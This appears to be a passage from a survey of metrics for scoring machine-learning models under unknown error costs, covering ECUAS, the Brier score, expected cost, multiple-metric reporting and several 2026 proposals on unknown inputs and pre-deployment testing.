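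Estienne and colleagues propose ECUAS, a measure for scoring models when nobody knows the prices. It sets the price of an error at 1 and averages the cost over all the review prices γ that could make a difference, weighting each by γⁿ⁻¹. At n = 1, all review prices count equally. At n = 0, low ones count for more, which suits users for whom errors are expensive compared with reviews. For a two-class model, the n = 1 version equals four times the Brier score, or 0.36 in the running example. An error at a confidence of 0.99 is penalized about 5.5 times as heavily as one at 0.65 when n = 0, 2.3 times as heavily when n = 1, and almost equally when n = 128.

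The choice of n can reverse a ranking. Estienne and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ResNet20 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10. Lower scores are better, and always reporting the overall class frequencies scores 1. ResNet20 did better at n = 0 (0.24 against 0.31), while VGG19 did better at n = 1 (0.127 against 0.141). VGG19 made fewer mistakes but was more overconfident.

They found a similar reversal when they compared ways of getting a confidence from one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 455 trivia questions. At n = 1, asking the model to state its confidence scored slightly better than multiplying its token probabilities (0.113 against 0.121), though the difference could easily be chance. At n = 0, asking the model scored much worse (0.503 against 0.213).

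Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge how bad errors are. They also assume that users will treat the confidences as probabilities and minimise their expected loss. They say the measure may not be appropriate for users who plan to find a cut-off by trial and error.

Averaging over every possible weight for an error, meaning the number of reviews it is as bad as, can also include weights that no real user has. Flores and colleagues discuss this criticism, which medical statisticians had made of the Brier score, and derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average over only a plausible range. If every user of P and Q weights an error at between 10 and 50 reviews, P is better for all of them, so no average is needed. But if the users' weights are spread evenly between 3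 and 10, the average loss is equivalent to 430 reviews for P and 440 for Q, so P has the better average although Q is better for almost half of the users. The average suits an organisation that serves all these users and bears all the losses itself, but users who bear the losses from their own errors should compare P and Q at their own weight.

### What expected cost leaves out

Even users who agree on penalties need to know how often each kind of input occurs. Ferrer and Ramos point out that nobody knows the distribution of real data, so any test result is a prediction about future inputs. Suppose all 20 of P's errors are on black cats, which make up 2% of the inputs, while Q labels black cats correctly and makes its errors elsewhere. If the share of black cats rises to 10%, P makes about 100 errors per 1,000 inputs and Q about 55. With a penalty of 20 per error, P's total penalty is about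 2,280 and Q's about 1,150, although P's was much lower than Q's before. Flores and colleagues avoid a related problem by assuming that the proportions of the two classes stay fixed.

Rare, expensive errors are hard to measure even when the distribution is stable. Suppose one kind of error occurs once in 10,000 inputs and costs as much as 1,000 reviews. On average, it adds the cost of 0.1 reviews per input, as much as referring a tenth of all cases. A random audit of 3,000 inputs has a 74% chance of containing no such error, in which case the estimated cost leaves it out. If the audit contains exactly one, the estimated cost of this kind of error is more than three times the true value. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the true value takes about 25 examples of the error, which requires about 250,000 labelled inputs unless active testing can reduce the number.

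The formula also assumes that each error or referral adds a fixed amount to the total, however many others there are. If a hospital's reviewers can handle only 200 of every 1,000 cases, P's last 100 referrals will wait much longer than the others or get no review. Flores and colleagues recommend different measures for independent decisions and for decisions that share a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds. Errors can also interact. Twenty wrong decisions about one small group may do more harm than 20 spread over the whole population, but a formula that gives every error the same weight counts them equally.

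The main drawback for developers is that expected cost, like the Brier score, doesn't show whether errors form groups. If a model makes 20 confident errors on black cats, its developers can collect pictures of black cats and retrain it, but they have no obvious next step if the 20 errors are unrelated. Expected cost can help someone choose a finished model, but developers need a list of blind spots, with the number of errors in each, to plan another repair.

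### One measure or several

Chen's thesis reports four measures instead of one. Chen justifies this by citing *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Chen describes as recommending a combination of metrics for measuring blind spots.

Tianxing He and colleagues studied blind spots in the automatic scores used to evaluate summaries, translations and other generated text, rather than in the models that produce it. By "blind spots" they mean defects in a text that a score fails to penalise. They damaged good texts and checked whether the scores fell. When they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones, the default version of a score called MAUVE fell by 99.4% if the damage was at the end of the text but by only 1.3% if it was at the beginning. Another score, UniEval, was 0.905 for a text that merely claimed to be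 a coherent and relevant summary, compared with 0.864 for real summaries. They advise using several metrics that "can cover each other's blind spots".

This supports Chen's choice only by analogy, which holds only if the measures fail in different ways. Chen's four partly do, since average confidence shows problems with some repairs that would wrongly score well on the count of confident errors. But none of the four depends on whether the errors form groups, so the model that fails on black cats and the one with 20 unrelated errors could score the same on all four. Adding a count of errors per known group would help more than adding a fifth measure of overall performance.

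He and colleagues also give a more direct argument against relying on a single combined score. When they cut off the ends of summaries, the precision part of the BERTScore metric rose and the recall part fell. The combined score didn't fall, although the summaries had lost information. They recommend reporting all three numbers or giving recall more weight. Expected cost can also miss a loss, because the many minor errors a repair prevents can offset a few serious new ones.

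One objection to using several measures is that authors can emphasise whichever one looks best. If a repair has no effect and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant change, the chance that at least one does is about 19% with four independent measures and about 40% with ten. Measures of the same model are usually correlated, so the real figures are lower. But authors can also choose among thresholds, datasets and versions of the repair, as Chen's headline reduction of 32.7% illustrates.

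A single score doesn't remove this freedom. An author with the results for ResNet20 and VGG19 could make either one win by choosing n, and the developer of P or Q could do the same by choosing a price. In both cases, the remedy is for authors to commit to their choices before they see any results, as in the protocol for comparing repairs. They could name expected cost at a stated price as the main measure and also require, for example, that no known group gets worse and that accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point. Such a plan uses several measures but leaves no choice about what counts as success. It works only if outsiders can verify that the authors made the plan before they saw the results.

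Authors should also publish the numbers of errors, referrals and lost answers behind the score. Readers who weight these outcomes differently can then calculate their own score, as with P and Q, which they can't do from the published total alone.

Medical researchers have had the same debate about models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should have its best expected value when the model reports the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the popular F1 score meets neither. The criteria are useful for discarding poor measures, but they don't narrow the choice to a single score.

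### Proposals from 2026

New studies continue to introduce their own measures. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) examines inputs that closely resemble a model's known classes but belong to none of them. It reports how often a method wrongly accepts such inputs when the model's confidence is high. On aircraft pictures, several existing methods did so more than 95% of the time at their usual settings. The ViM method had a low rate, but it also rejected 84% of the pictures from known classes. Because the new measure would be misleading by itself, the study compares methods at equal rates of rejecting known inputs.

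*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common rule for when to stop testing. The rule concerns the chance that the next use produces a kind of failure nobody has seen before, which the Good–Turing formula also estimates. Developers often check their results repeatedly and stop when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often developers check.

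The method works like a gambler betting repeatedly against the claim that the chance of the next test revealing a new kind of failure is still at least, for example, 1%. The gambler gains a little money on each test that reveals no new kind of failure and loses some on each test that does. If the money grows 20-fold, the developers can reject the claim with 95% confidence. A gambler who bet the maximum every time would need about 300 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. The actual method needs more because it spreads its bets over different stakes and starting points, to allow for the chance falling as testing continues. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the method gave tighter limits on this chance than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

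The basic version assumes that test inputs come from a fixed deployment distribution, although Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution. It also doesn't measure whether a repair worked. Once testers have recorded one mislabelled black cat, later ones may not count as new, so the limit can fall below 1% while the model still mislabels every black cat.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that safety benchmarks almost never deal with entirely unforeseen behaviour. It recommends a reporting rule instead of a score, under which benchmark creators would list the risks they cover, the risks they leave out and their assumptions about use. The list would help readers judge what a reduction in errors covers, but it wouldn't make two reductions comparable.

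These are all recent proposals from individual research groups, and it is too early to say how widely others will adopt them. Older, well-founded measures have spread slowly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. The review found the Brier score, which dates from 1950, in fewer than 15% of the evaluations of two-class models, and log loss in fewer than 5%. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. Flores and colleagues have released a software package, briertools, to make the alternatives easier to use.
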